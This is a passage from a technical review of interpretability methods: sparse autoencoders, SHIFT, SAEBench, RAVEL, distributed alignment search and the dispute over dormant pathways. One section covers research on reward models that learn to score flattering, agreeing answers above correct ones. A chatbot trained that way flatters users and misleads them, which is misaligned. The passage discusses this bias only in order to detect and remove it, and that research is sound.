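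The test suite uses pairs of professions from Bias in Bios and adds Amazon reviews in which the product category and the reviewer's opinion are correlated. A probe trained to detect the cue selects the features, with no human judgment. This makes the test fast but requires labels for the cue, which SHIFT did not need. The score therefore measures how well an SAE separates two known properties, not whether a person could find an unknown one.

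Karvonen and colleagues compared seven kinds of SAE. In Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features at the same time, did best on this score. Most other kinds got worse as they grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features. This is likely because a larger SAE splits one broad feature into many narrow ones, so switching off a few leaves most of the cue in place. The Matryoshka SAEs did not have this advantage in the smaller Pythia-160M.

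These rankings now look doubtful. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested the score on artificial activations built from known features, so the true quality of each SAE was known. With ten features switched off, the score tracked true quality fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.65. But a perfect SAE, built from the known features themselves, scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 features switched off, the correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to get worse scores. In Gemma-2-2B, the scores of two out of four SAEs fell during training, even with only ten features switched off. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using the score.

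Images are a harder test in one respect, because there are no words to delete. In *Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju (2026) studied CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions. CLIP classified celebrities as blond or dark-haired, and gender was the proxy. The researchers used CLIP to sort the photographs by gender, found the SAE features that differed most between the two groups, and removed the corresponding directions from photographs that seemed likely to be misclassified. In the larger of two CLIP models, worst-group accuracy rose from 73.4% to 85.2%, and average accuracy also rose. A competing method that uses no SAE but needs additional data reached 84.6% in the worst group, so the SAE's contribution may be small here as well.

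### Correctness and flattery

Chatbot developers often use a *reward model*, a network that scores possible responses, and train the chatbot to produce responses with high scores. If people prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model may learn to give high scores to flattery instead of correctness. Separating correctness from flattery is more important than separating profession from gender, and several groups have attempted it since 2025.

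Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, used questions in which the user suggests an answer, sometimes a wrong one. They added the sentence "Yes, you are right." to some responses, so that it accompanied the correct answer about four times as often as the wrong one. They trained an encoder to split each text's representation into two parts, one statistically independent of the added sentence, and trained the reward model on that part alone. On test data where the sentence was a less reliable or even misleading sign of correctness, their model's lowest accuracy was 63%, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model and 54% for an earlier method.

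The cue is again a fixed string of words that a researcher could delete. The mathematical guarantee is also narrower than the title suggests, since it covers only properties independent of the cue, and correctness was not independent of it in this training data.

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) likewise tests reward models on responses that are flattering but wrong. An ordinary reward model did worst when its training data contained many flattering responses, and the debiased one performed better in that case. *BiasReducer* (2026) is more similar to SHIFT because it uses a network like an SAE, but it trains particular features to represent flattery, length and confidence, whereas sparsity alone does not determine which feature will represent which attribute.

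In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) switched off ordinary SAE features in six already trained reward models. The main cue they targeted was formatting, such as headings and bold type. They generated 500 pairs of responses with the same wording but different formatting, then switched off the ten features that showed the largest and most consistent difference. Where a wrong response had better formatting than the correct one, accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points on average. They also tested politeness, which is closer to flattery, in one of the models. Adding polite phrases to the wrong responses lowered its accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and applying the same method raised it to 66.0%.

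Sun and colleagues argue that the SAE was essential, because subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain responses brought accuracy close to chance. But they subtracted the same vector from both kinds of response, which leaves the difference between the two unchanged at any one layer, so it is a poor way to remove formatting. A fairer comparison would delete the direction of the average difference, as mean projection does.

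In all of these studies, the researchers chose the cue in advance, so the studies do not test SHIFT's main advantage, that a person can use it to find a cue nobody had thought of.

### Why removing a cue can cost accuracy

Switching off the formatting features improved the reward models, but it also lowered their accuracy by 5.1 points on average where the correct response had the better formatting. Where the formatting was the same, accuracy fell by only 1.0 point.

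The biography classifiers show the same trade-off. Judging by the table, accuracy on male professors and female nurses fell from about 99% to 93% in Pythia and from nearly 100% to 78% in Gemma when SHIFT switched off the gender features. Retraining raised it to 95% in Pythia and 97% in Gemma. Testing only on these two groups, the only ones in the training data, would have made SHIFT look harmful.

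Such losses can occur because the cue carries real information. If most nurses in a population are women, gender is some evidence of profession when a biography is vague. The edit may also damage the model's information about profession, as happened with the neurons, which encoded both gender and profession. But in Gemma, most of the information about profession must have survived, since retraining a linear classifier recovered it.

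Fereshte Khani and Percy Liang found a third reason, which the Stanford AI Lab explains with a small linear model. It applies even if the target fact determines the answer completely and the removal damages nothing. In a simplified version of their example, the correct answer is 2*x* + 2*y*, and the cue is *s* = *x* + 2*y*. The only training example has *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, so the answer is 2 and the cue is 1. Many combinations of weights fit this example, and training tends to find the one with the smallest weights.

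- Without the cue, that is 2*x*, which ignores *y* because *y* was zero in training.
- With the cue, it is *x* + *s*, which equals 2*x* + 2*y* and is correct for every input.

The cue happened to contain correct information about something absent from the training data. If the cue had been *x* − 2*y* instead, the model would have learned 2*x* − 2*y*, and removing the cue would have improved accuracy. Whether removal raises or lowers accuracy therefore depends on how the cue relates to the answer in cases missing from the training data.

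Khani and Liang saw both effects in photographs of celebrities. Their network had to detect lipstick, and it received as an extra input whether the person was wearing earrings, which often go with lipstick. Withholding this cue lowered overall accuracy by one point, from 82%. Accuracy fell for people who wore both or neither and rose substantially for people who wore only one. The network had been right about only 33% of people with earrings but no lipstick, so this group had the most room for improvement. Khani and Liang also proved that, for linear models, removing one cue makes the model more sensitive to any other that remains. A person who uses SHIFT and overlooks a second cue may therefore increase the model's reliance on it.

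## Country, continent and language in facts about cities

In the biographies, a few words such as "she" carried most of the information about gender, and deleting them worked about as well as editing the model. There are no such words to delete in a fact about a city, because the name "Paris" is itself tied to France, Europe and French. A model that places Paris in Europe may be recalling the continent directly, inferring it from the country, or recalling everything about Paris at once. When the question is about the continent, the continent is the target fact, and the country and language are proxies.

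*RAVEL* (Resolving Attribute-Value Entanglements in Language Models), by Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), is a benchmark that tests whether a method can change one attribute inside a model without changing the others. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each city has a country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude. The researchers used Llama2-7B, a language model from Meta, and kept the 800 cities and 90 prompt templates on which it did best. The model answered 97% of the resulting questions correctly, so the tests concern facts it knows.

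### Copying part of Tokyo into Paris

Llama2 completes the prompt "Paris is in the continent of" with "Europe". For an interchange intervention, a researcher also runs the model on a second prompt, such as "Tokyo is a large city", and copies part of the activation at "Tokyo" into the activation at "Paris". The part is a *subspace*, which means a set of *k* directions at right angles to each other. If these directions, each of length 1, are the rows of a matrix *R*, the new activation is

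*h*<sub>new</sub> = *h*<sub>Paris</sub> + *R*<sup>T</sup>(*R h*<sub>Tokyo</sub> − *R h*<sub>Paris</sub>).

*R h* lists the activation's components along the *k* directions. The bracket contains the difference between Tokyo's and Paris's components, and *R*<sup>T</sup> converts it back into a change to the whole activation. Suppose Paris has the activation (3, 1), Tokyo has (−4, 5), and the subspace is the single direction (0.6, 0.8). The components are 2.6 for Paris and 1.6 for Tokyo, a difference of −1. Adding −1 × (0.6, 0.8) to (3, 1) gives (2.4, 0.2). Its component along the direction is now 1.6, the same as Tokyo's, and its component at right angles to the direction is unchanged.

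If the subspace encodes the continent and nothing else, the edited model should complete "Paris is in the continent of" with "Asia" but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". A subspace that encoded the city's identity would pass the first test but fail the second, because the model would answer "Japanese".

Asking two questions after one edit avoids a weakness of the verb experiments, where an edit might have changed only the predicted verb. The edit comes at the end of the city's name, so in "Paris is in the continent of", the model has not yet processed the question. The prompt about Tokyo contains no question either, so the copied part is unlikely to be a finished answer.

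Huang and colleagues score each attribute in three ways:

- *Cause* is the share of interventions after which a question about the edited attribute gets the second city's answer.
- *Iso*, short for isolation, is the share after which a question about another attribute still gets the first city's answer, averaged over the other attributes.
- *Disentangle* is the average of Cause and Iso.

Suppose a researcher copies the continent subspace between many pairs of cities, and the continent changes 80% of the time, while the country stays the same 60% of the time and the language 90%. Cause is then 80, Iso is 75 (the average of 60 and 90), and Disentangle is 77.5 (the average of Cause and Iso).

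Disentangle is an ordinary average, not the harmonic mean that Canby and colleagues used. An edit that does nothing therefore scores about 50, so a score near 50 doesn't show that an edit succeeded.

### How DAS finds a subspace

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns the directions by trying out interventions:

1. Start with *k* random directions at right angles to each other.
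2. Run the model on a question about one city, copying the components along those directions from a run on another city.
3. Compute the loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability of the answer that the hypothesis predicts. For the continent of Paris with Tokyo's value copied in, that answer is "Asia".
4. Adjust the directions slightly to reduce the loss, then repeat with other pairs of cities. The model's own weights stay fixed.

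Unlike a probe, DAS looks for directions that change the model's answer. But its loss does not discourage it from copying the country along with the continent, since "Asia" becomes likely either way. Huang and colleagues therefore proposed *multi-task DAS*, which adds a penalty for disturbing the other attributes:

*L* = *L*<sub>Cause</sub> + average of *L*<sub>Iso</sub> over the other attributes.

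*L*<sub>Cause</sub> is the loss from step 3. *L*<sub>Iso</sub> has the same form, but *p* is the probability that the model keeps its original answer to a question about another attribute. Suppose that after the edit, the model gives "Asia" a probability of 0.8 on the continent question, "French" 0.5 on the language question and "France" 0.25 on the country question. *L*<sub>Cause</sub> is only 0.22, so DAS has little left to improve. The losses for language and country are 0.69 and 1.39, which average 1.04 and raise the total to 1.26. Most of the loss left to reduce therefore comes from changes to the language and country answers.

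Huang and colleagues tried subspaces of 32 to 2,048 directions, out of 4,096, and larger ones generally raised Cause and lowered Iso.

### Results in Llama2-7B

The table gives scores on entities the methods had not seen in training. The first column of scores averages all five kinds of entity, and the others are for cities alone.

| Method | All entities: Disentangle | Cities: Cause | Cities: Iso | Cities: Disentangle |
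|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the whole activation | 40.5 | – | – | – |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 42.2 | 35.2 | 38.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 23.7 | 81.9 | 52.8 |
| R-LACE | 48.8 | 46.2 | 51.6 | 48.9 |
| Neuron mask | 52.2 | 61.0 | 52.6 | 56.8 |
| Multi-task neuron mask | 53.7 | 59.9 | 63.8 | 61.8 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 73.0 | 51.3 | 62.1 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 57.1 | 89.8 | 73.4 |

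Principal components are the directions along which activations vary most. R-LACE is the erasure method from the verb experiments, but here the researchers copied the directions it found instead of deleting them. A neuron mask selects individual neurons to copy and, like DAS, is trained using interventions.

The four methods that learned from interventions did best. The SAE and R-LACE scored about the same overall as doing nothing, which would score roughly 48 because the model answers about 95% of the questions correctly. The SAE's score for cities is a little higher because it rarely changes anything. With the harmonic mean, the SAE would score 37 on cities, slightly below the principal components at 38, while DAS would score 60 and multi-task DAS 70.

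For cities, the multi-task penalty raised Iso by 38.5 points and lowered Cause by 15.9 points. Copying the continent subspace found by ordinary DAS also changed the time zone 62% of the time. This may be partly because many time zone names begin with a continent, as in "Asia/Shanghai".

In a second test, which used familiar cities in unseen prompts, multi-task DAS scored 65.6 across all entities and ordinary DAS scored 57.3. This test is easier to pass by memorising. Linear probes read every attribute of familiar cities perfectly in unseen prompts, but on unseen cities they identified the country only 78% of the time and the latitude 18% of the time. With at most 800 cities and 4,096 numbers in each activation, a linear probe can fit almost any set of labels, so its perfect score on familiar cities is weak evidence of how the model stores their attributes.

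The attributes became easier to separate in later layers. In the early layers, the country subspaces found by multi-task DAS did not work on new cities. From layer 8, they changed the country fairly often, but Iso was only about 0.5. Iso rose to 0.8 by layer 16, halfway through the model, where the Disentangle score peaked. This may be because the early layers mostly represent which city it is, and the attributes get their own directions only as later layers add facts about the city.

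No method separated country from language, or latitude from longitude. Changing one attribute in either pair tended to change the other, even with the multi-task penalty. These pairs were hard to separate for all five supervised methods, which were R-LACE and the ordinary and multi-task versions of the neuron mask and DAS. Language and continent, however, could be separated.

### Later methods and newer models

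DAS needs a researcher to choose where in the text to intervene. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network to make that choice. The network receives a description such as "the country of a city" and the model's activations on both prompts, then selects which tokens (words or pieces of words) to copy between and which subspace to copy. In Llama3-8B, HyperDAS scored 84.7 across the five kinds of entity, compared with 76.0 for multi-task DAS. For cities, both Cause and Iso improved, Cause from 55.8 to 70.8 and Iso from 77.9 to 93.9.

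A network this flexible can score highly without finding any attribute inside the model. If its input includes the prompt's question, it can copy everything when the question is about the edited attribute and nothing otherwise. Sun and colleagues prevented this by hiding the question from the network.

They also found that the network usually read from the last token of one city's name but wrote to the second-last token of the other. If it had located the country, one would expect it to read and write at the same position. A version that treats both prompts alike scored only 76.9 overall, barely above multi-task DAS, but the drop came mainly from verbs. For cities, this version averaged 83.9, slightly better than the unrestricted one, so the improvement on cities doesn't depend on reading and writing at different positions.

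Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) included RAVEL's cities in *MIB*, a wider benchmark of interpretability methods, keeping only the continent, country and language. Half of the test questions ask about the edited attribute and half about another one, and the score is the percentage that get the expected answer. A method that changes nothing scores about 50, because it gets at least the second half right. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, later reported results in Llama-3.1-8B for two new versions of DAS that pass the activation through a nonlinear function before choosing what to copy. The table gives the scores in each method's best layer, and the last row shows the simpler of the two new versions.

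| Method | Gemma-2-2B: continent | Gemma: country | Gemma: language | Llama-3.1-8B: continent | Llama: country | Llama: language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the whole activation | 62 | 57 | 56 | 62 | 53 | 57 |
| SAE features, learned mask | 72 | 56 | 59 | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| Neurons, learned mask | 71 | 65 | 58 | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| DAS | 85 | 67 | 70 | 83 | 64 | 70 |
| Nonlinear DAS | – | – | – | 89 | 79 | 79 |

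The continent was again much easier to isolate than the country or the language. In Llama-3.1, the nonlinear version raised the country score by 15 points and the language score by 9, so these attributes may be more separate than linear methods can detect. But Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough method can find almost any variable, including one the model doesn't have. The more flexible of the two new versions did no better than the simpler one, which is somewhat reassuring. The new method in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) scored below ordinary DAS on all three attributes in both models, although it beat the other published methods in all but one case.

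### Sparse autoencoders on the same test

The SAE in the original experiment may have done badly because of how the researchers selected its features. They trained a linear classifier to predict an attribute from the features and kept those with large weights. A large weight shows only that a feature carries information about the attribute. SAEBench, the SAE test suite from the previous section, instead uses interventions to learn which features to copy. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of making a model place Paris in Japan while it still answers that Parisians speak French.

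Chanin tested a publicly available SAE for Gemma-2-2B with features selected this way, and it scored 0.706, with a Cause score of 0.676. Another SAE for the same model scored 0.717 in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), with 0.698 for Cause and 0.736 for Iso. Unlike the SAE for Llama2, these SAEs change the attribute most of the time. The training method in *C²R* (2026) reduces two common faults in SAE features but leaves the RAVEL score about the same.

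The RAVEL score did better in Chanin's audit than SAEBench's score for removing spurious correlations. Repeating the test on one SAE with different random seeds hardly changed the result, and differences above 0.004 were reliable. The RAVEL score was one of only seven measures out of 34 that could reliably distinguish similar SAEs. The Cause score alone was much noisier, and differences had to exceed 0.075 to be reliable. Chanin couldn't check the RAVEL score against SAEs of known quality, because those use artificial activations and the test needs a real language model to answer questions.

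A good score also doesn't show that an SAE was worth training. In the table above, SAE features did no better overall than the model's own neurons. *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (Chaudhary and Geiger, 2024) had already found a similar result for country and continent in a much smaller model. In layer 1, neurons scored about 71, the best of four SAEs scored 73, and DAS scored about 95. The other three SAEs scored below 60, partly because SAEs reproduce activations imperfectly. In one of the two sets of prompts, when an activation was replaced with one SAE's reconstruction and nothing else was edited, the model could answer only 56% of the questions it had previously got right.

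### Why two attributes may not come apart

The simplest explanation for an inseparable pair is that the method failed. All five supervised methods agreed about the pairs in Llama2, but they could all have failed for the same reason. Each copied a linear part of the activation at a single token, so all five would miss an attribute that the model stores across several tokens or in a nonlinear form. The gains from HyperDAS and nonlinear DAS suggest that the early methods missed something.

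The model may also have merged the two attributes into one variable, as in the small network that stored only *m*. This is somewhat less likely for country and language, because some cities share only one of them. Geneva and Zurich are both in Switzerland but have different main languages, and French is the main language of both Paris and Montreal, which are in different countries. A model with only one variable for both attributes would get some of these cities wrong.

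Alternatively, the model may store the country and derive the language from it in a later layer. Changing the country would then change the language too, however precise the edit. This dependence would be real, but it would run only one way. Changing only the language should leave the country as it was, whereas with a merged variable, changing either would change the other. Huang and colleagues found changes both ways, which fits a merged variable better than a derivation. But it fits a failed method just as well, because a subspace that includes a little too much for one attribute would probably do so for the other.

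On unseen prompts, intervening on the language subspace from multi-task DAS left the other attributes unchanged 90% of the time, but it changed the language only 20% of the time, compared with 54% for ordinary DAS. The penalty kept the country unchanged largely by preventing the language from changing.

Latitude and longitude need a different explanation. They are the least correlated of the pairs that Huang and colleagues discuss, so a model has no obvious reason to merge them. The answers for both are numbers, though, which might lead the model to process them together. The model may also have no general direction for latitude. If it stores each city's coordinates separately, giving Paris the latitude of Tokyo requires copying something that identifies Tokyo, which changes the longitude as well. The probes' poor accuracy on the latitude of unseen cities is consistent with this. HyperDAS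 also found very similar subspaces for latitude and longitude, although its subspaces for all city attributes were fairly similar.

Country and continent differ from the other pairs because a city's country almost always determines its continent. Paris and Berlin are in different countries on the same continent, but few countries other than Turkey and Russia have cities on more than one continent. One cell of the four-cell table from the first section is therefore nearly empty, and collecting more cities would not fill it. A model could store only each city's country and still answer almost every question about continents correctly.

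GPT-2 small does not seem to derive a city's continent from its country after layer 1. Chaudhary and Geiger used DAS to change a city's country in that layer while keeping its continent. The model gave the new country 94% of the time and the old continent 93% of the time. When they changed the continent instead, it gave the new continent 94% of the time and the old country 99% of the time. The edited model could place Paris in both Japan and Europe. If it derived the continent from the country after that layer, the continent should have changed too.

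However, the experiment used only 40 cities, and the researchers drew both the training and test interventions from them. The country subspace took up about three quarters of the activation's 768 dimensions. With so few cities and so many dimensions, DAS may have found a separation that works only for these 40. This is an instance of a more general doubt, which the next section examines, about whether DAS results reflect the model or DAS's own training.

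### The assumption that attributes are separate

A critic can object that RAVEL sets in advance which concepts a model should keep separate. The Iso test requires the model to still place Paris in Europe after a researcher has changed the city's country to Japan. A model that answered "Asia" would be reasoning correctly from the edited fact, but the benchmark would count this as an error. The requirement makes more sense for language, because a city can come under another country's control and keep its language.

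*MIB* makes the assumption explicit in its hypothesis about the model, which has one variable each for country, continent and language, and another for the attribute in the question. The output is the value of that attribute. No arrow leads from country to continent, so under this hypothesis changing the country variable does not change the continent variable. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that a model's concepts may not relate to those that people use for the same task.

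Huang and colleagues concede that a perfect score may be impossible, and they regard inseparable attributes as a finding about how the model organises its knowledge. They still prefer methods with higher scores, assuming that the methods are faithful to the model. That assumption is hard to check with the score. If a model has merged country and language, a faithful method will score badly on that pair, and a method that scores well must have created a separation that the model doesn't make. Since nobody knows the highest score a faithful method could reach on a given model, a rise from 64 to 79 could mean that the new method finds more of the separations the model makes or that it creates ones the model doesn't make.

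The assumption determines only which answers count as correct, and the interventions don't depend on it. A rival hypothesis could say that the model derives the continent from the country. It would predict "Asia" after a change of country, and a researcher could train and score DAS on that prediction instead. If the rival hypothesis predicted the answers better on unseen cities, that would be evidence that the continent depends on the country inside the model, at least for methods not flexible enough to fit both hypotheses equally well.

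## Film-review sentiment and learned interventions that overshoot

DAS adjusts a direction until copying the model's activation along it from one input to another changes the answer as a hypothesis predicts. The model may already have been using that direction, or the training may have found a way to change the answer that the model never uses. The second can happen even when no proxy is involved.

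Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, gave Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, film reviews such as "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". The target fact is whether the review is positive. They measured the answer by the log odds of "terrible" over "great", and they call the change in these log odds when a negative review replaces a positive one the *total effect*. The model computes its answer from a single activation of 896 numbers, the last layer's output at the last word. Copying all 896 numbers from the negative review therefore produces exactly the total effect. Copying only the component along one direction that DAS had learned changed the log odds by 2.98 times the total effect.

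Researchers usually take a larger effect as stronger evidence that a direction carries a property. By that standard, one direction carries the review's sentiment better than the whole activation that contains it, because intervening on the direction has a larger effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz propose copying the whole activation as a reference for such results. Copying involves no training, so its effect comes from the model alone.

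### Why a part can have more effect than the whole

Let Δ be the difference between the two runs' activations, and let *w* list how fast the log odds rise with each number in the activation. For small changes, adding a vector *v* to the activation moves the answer by *w·v*. Copying the whole activation adds Δ, so its effect is *w·Δ*. Copying along a direction *d* of length 1 adds only (*d·Δ*)*d*, so its effect is

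(*w·d*)(*d·Δ*).

The first factor is how strongly the answer responds to the direction, and the second is how much the two inputs differ along it. For a full set of perpendicular directions, the pieces (*d·Δ*)*d* add up to Δ, so their effects add up to *w·Δ*. One direction's effect can therefore exceed the total only if the other directions together move the answer the opposite way.

Suppose that the input changes only the first of two numbers, so Δ = (1, 0), and that the answer depends only on the second, so *w* = (0, 1).

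| What the researcher copies | Added to the activation | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The component along (1, 1)/√2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| The component along (1, −1)/√2 | (0.5, −0.5) | −0.5 |

The model's answer here does not depend on the fact. Copying along the diagonal turns part of the difference in the first number into a change in the second, which the answer does depend on. The answer then follows the fact only because of the intervention. A successful learned intervention therefore does not prove that the answer followed the fact before the intervention.

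The problem is milder when the answer does depend on the fact. With *w* = (1, 1) and the same Δ, copying the whole activation has an effect of 1, and so does copying along (1, 0), the only direction in which the inputs differ. The largest effect, 1.207, comes instead from copying along the direction halfway between *w* and Δ. Copying at right angles to that halfway direction has an effect of −0.207.

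If the angle between *w* and Δ is θ, intervening along a single direction can have at most ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times the effect of applying the whole of Δ. Across tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7°, which gives a factor of about 3.3. For the film reviews, the angle gives a maximum of 3.14, close to the 2.98 that DAS reached.

### Changing only the training objective

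The usual DAS loss keeps falling as the answer moves further, even past the answer that the other input would produce. Tanyel and Ayvaz retrained DAS from the same starting directions, but with a loss that penalised effects smaller or larger than the total effect.

They ran both versions on the final activation, using 90 tasks and 14 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The usual version exceeded the total effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model, and each model's median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the total effect. With the new loss, the typical result was within about 3% of the total effect, which is expected because the new loss targets the total effect. If the objective determines how far the answer moves, that distance cannot measure how well the direction represents the fact.

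A proxy could explain the overshoot without DAS being at fault. If a second property changed along with the fact and pushed the answer the other way, copying everything would understate the fact's effect, and DAS would be right to leave that property out. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on verb agreement, where the standard pairs change the noun as well as its number, as with "senators" and "minister". When they changed only the number, DAS overshot by about the same amount. Changing only the noun had no effect on average. This rules out the noun as the cause, but these pairs cannot separate grammatical number from the plural form of the word.

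Testing on new sentences doesn't solve the problem either, because an overshoot that all sentences share will also occur on the new ones. On RAVEL's test prompts, DAS exceeded the total effect in 223 of the 224 cases where some single direction clearly could exceed it.

### Sites where copying the whole state does nothing

In earlier layers, the model spreads information over several words, so copying the activation at one word usually has less than the total effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore measured a separate reference effect for each word and layer. They measured the effect of copying the whole activation there alone and the effect it added to copying one other part of the sentence, and used the larger of the two.

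The table gives results for the film reviews as multiples of the total effect. For the last column, the researchers held the attention weights between words at their pre-intervention values.

| Where they intervened | Whole activation | DAS direction | DAS direction, attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
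| "I", layer 16 | about 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Last word, last layer | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

Intervening along the learned direction at "cherished" makes the last word attend more to "cherished", an effect that copying the whole activation does not have. Holding attention fixed removes almost all of the excess. At the last word in the last layer, there is no later attention to change, and the excess comes entirely from the geometry described above.

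DAS significantly exceeded the reference at 15,998 of 18,221 locations in six small models. At 4,300 locations, DAS changed the answer even though copying the whole activation had no significant effect. Most of these changes were small, with a median of 4% of the total effect, but a map of where DAS succeeds would still show the model using sentiment in places where sentiment has almost no influence on the answer.

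The objective also affected the result here. When the researchers penalised differences from the effect of copying the whole activation at the same location, DAS produced nearly the same effect.

Copying the whole activation is limited as a reference because it copies any proxy along with the fact. It can show how large an effect the model produces, but not which property is responsible. It can also miss a variable whose effect another variable cancels. Tanyel and Ayvaz respond that only the net effect reaches the output. That is enough to show that the model's answer doesn't depend on the fact through that location on these inputs, but the activation there could still contain a separate variable for the fact.

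### A benchmark ranking and a reporting check

CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 grammar tasks, ranks methods by how far their interventions shift the model's answer, and DAS came first. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared DAS's published scores with those of a baseline in the benchmark that copies the whole activation. DAS typically scored two to three times as high.

They also found that the benchmark's code had swapped two word positions, which affected 19 of the tasks. After they corrected the error, simple probes and differences between class averages scored about the same as the baseline. DAS, retrained with the corrected code, still scored above the baseline on all 19 tasks at every model size they re-ran. In the six models where they measured the reference at each location, the excess over that reference accounted for all of DAS's lead, so the lead does not show that DAS had found better places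 to intervene.

CausalGym also reports each method's score minus its score on a control task with arbitrary labels. By this measure, DAS was no better than the baseline on the median task at seven of nine model sizes.

RAVEL and *MIB* measure how often the answer changes to the right one, which can hide an overshoot. If DAS and copying the whole activation both get every answer right, they score the same, however far DAS has pushed the log odds. Where copying the whole activation gets some answers wrong, overshooting can raise DAS's accuracy. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that a method that scores above DAS may locate a variable better or may only overshoot more. This ambiguity applies to the nonlinear versions of DAS in the previous section.

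They recommend three steps for reporting a learned effect:

1. Measure the effect of copying the whole activation at the same location, with a confidence interval.
2. Report the learned effect as a multiple of it. Attribute any excess to the training objective, and don't count it as further evidence about the location.
3. If copying the whole activation has no clear effect, don't take the learned effect as evidence that the model uses the location.

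They also recommend repeating the intervention with attention fixed. A multiple below 1 doesn't count against a method, because one location may work only together with another. The best-known example of a misleading direction shows that a multiple of 1 or less doesn't prove a direction is correct either.

### The dispute over dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a network that returns its input *x* unchanged. It computes three hidden numbers, (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs twice the second plus the third. The first number is *disconnected* because it doesn't affect the output. The second is *dormant* because it is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed. Only the third carries the input to the output.

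Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher copies from a run on 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the disconnected and dormant numbers. The hidden numbers become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as in the run on 5. The intervention produces this output without changing the third number, which normally carries the input to the output. Copying all three numbers would also give 5, so comparing effect sizes would not show that this intervention works through a different path.

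Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Given "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the model should answer "Mary". Earlier work had shown that the model relies on whether the repeated name came first or second, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. An MLP is a block of neurons whose output the model adds to its main stream of activations. The researchers used DAS to learn one direction in that MLP and another in the main stream. They then copied the activation along each direction from a sentence with the names in the other order, which should make the model prefer the wrong name.

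The table shows how much each intervention reduced the model's preference for the right name. At 100% the preference is gone, and above 100% it has reversed on average.

| What they copied | MLP in layer 8 | Main stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction from DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

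Most of the effect in the MLP depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself. Removing the corresponding part in the residual stream made little difference, and Makelov and colleagues regard the residual-stream direction as faithful to the model. Intervening on that direction still has a larger effect than intervening on the whole activation, so a direction can be roughly right and still overshoot.

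They accept that the MLP might contain two real variables that cancel each other out, but think this unlikely because they found an even stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They also argue from linear algebra that such directions are likely in any MLP between two parts of the model that pass the information along.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural activations vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a faithful direction will often have a disconnected part too. They apply the test to the third number in the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the input. Copying its value from a run on input 5 into a run on input 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. Copying it without the disconnected part changes the output only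 to 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect. The test would therefore reject the right answer.

That 20% depends on leaving the remaining part at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as Wu and colleagues say the original code did, restores the full change to 5. But rescaling does the same for the misleading direction, so the test cannot distinguish the two directions in the toy network. This is because the network has only one output, which leaves only one possible direction once the disconnected part is removed. The GPT-2 result is better evidence, because the MLP has 768 outputs and because copying the whole MLP did not help the intervention at all.

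Wu and colleagues also criticise the experiments, in which the MLP direction changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases. They interpret this as a failure to find anything. They also show that the percentage in the table can mislead, since lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a reduction of about 50%. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several parts of the model contribute to the answer, and that three parts with this much effect would be enough to change the answer.

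The disagreement matters more for another experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues made a larger model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that DAS may have learned only to return the second fact's answer, and that the direction would probably fail on other facts.

Both groups accept that an intervention can make the fact affect the answer through a pathway that is inactive in normal runs. Wu and colleagues would treat a confirmed case as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". That is reasonable when asking what the model could do, but the −8% is more informative than the 46.7% about what its answer depended on before the intervention.

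### Activations that no input produces

Dormant pathways are one result of putting a model into a state that no real input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that this is hard to avoid. For example, suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1), both on the disc's edge, gives (1, 1), which is outside it. In real models, they found activations outside the natural range when using DAS, differences between class averages, and SAE reconstructions.

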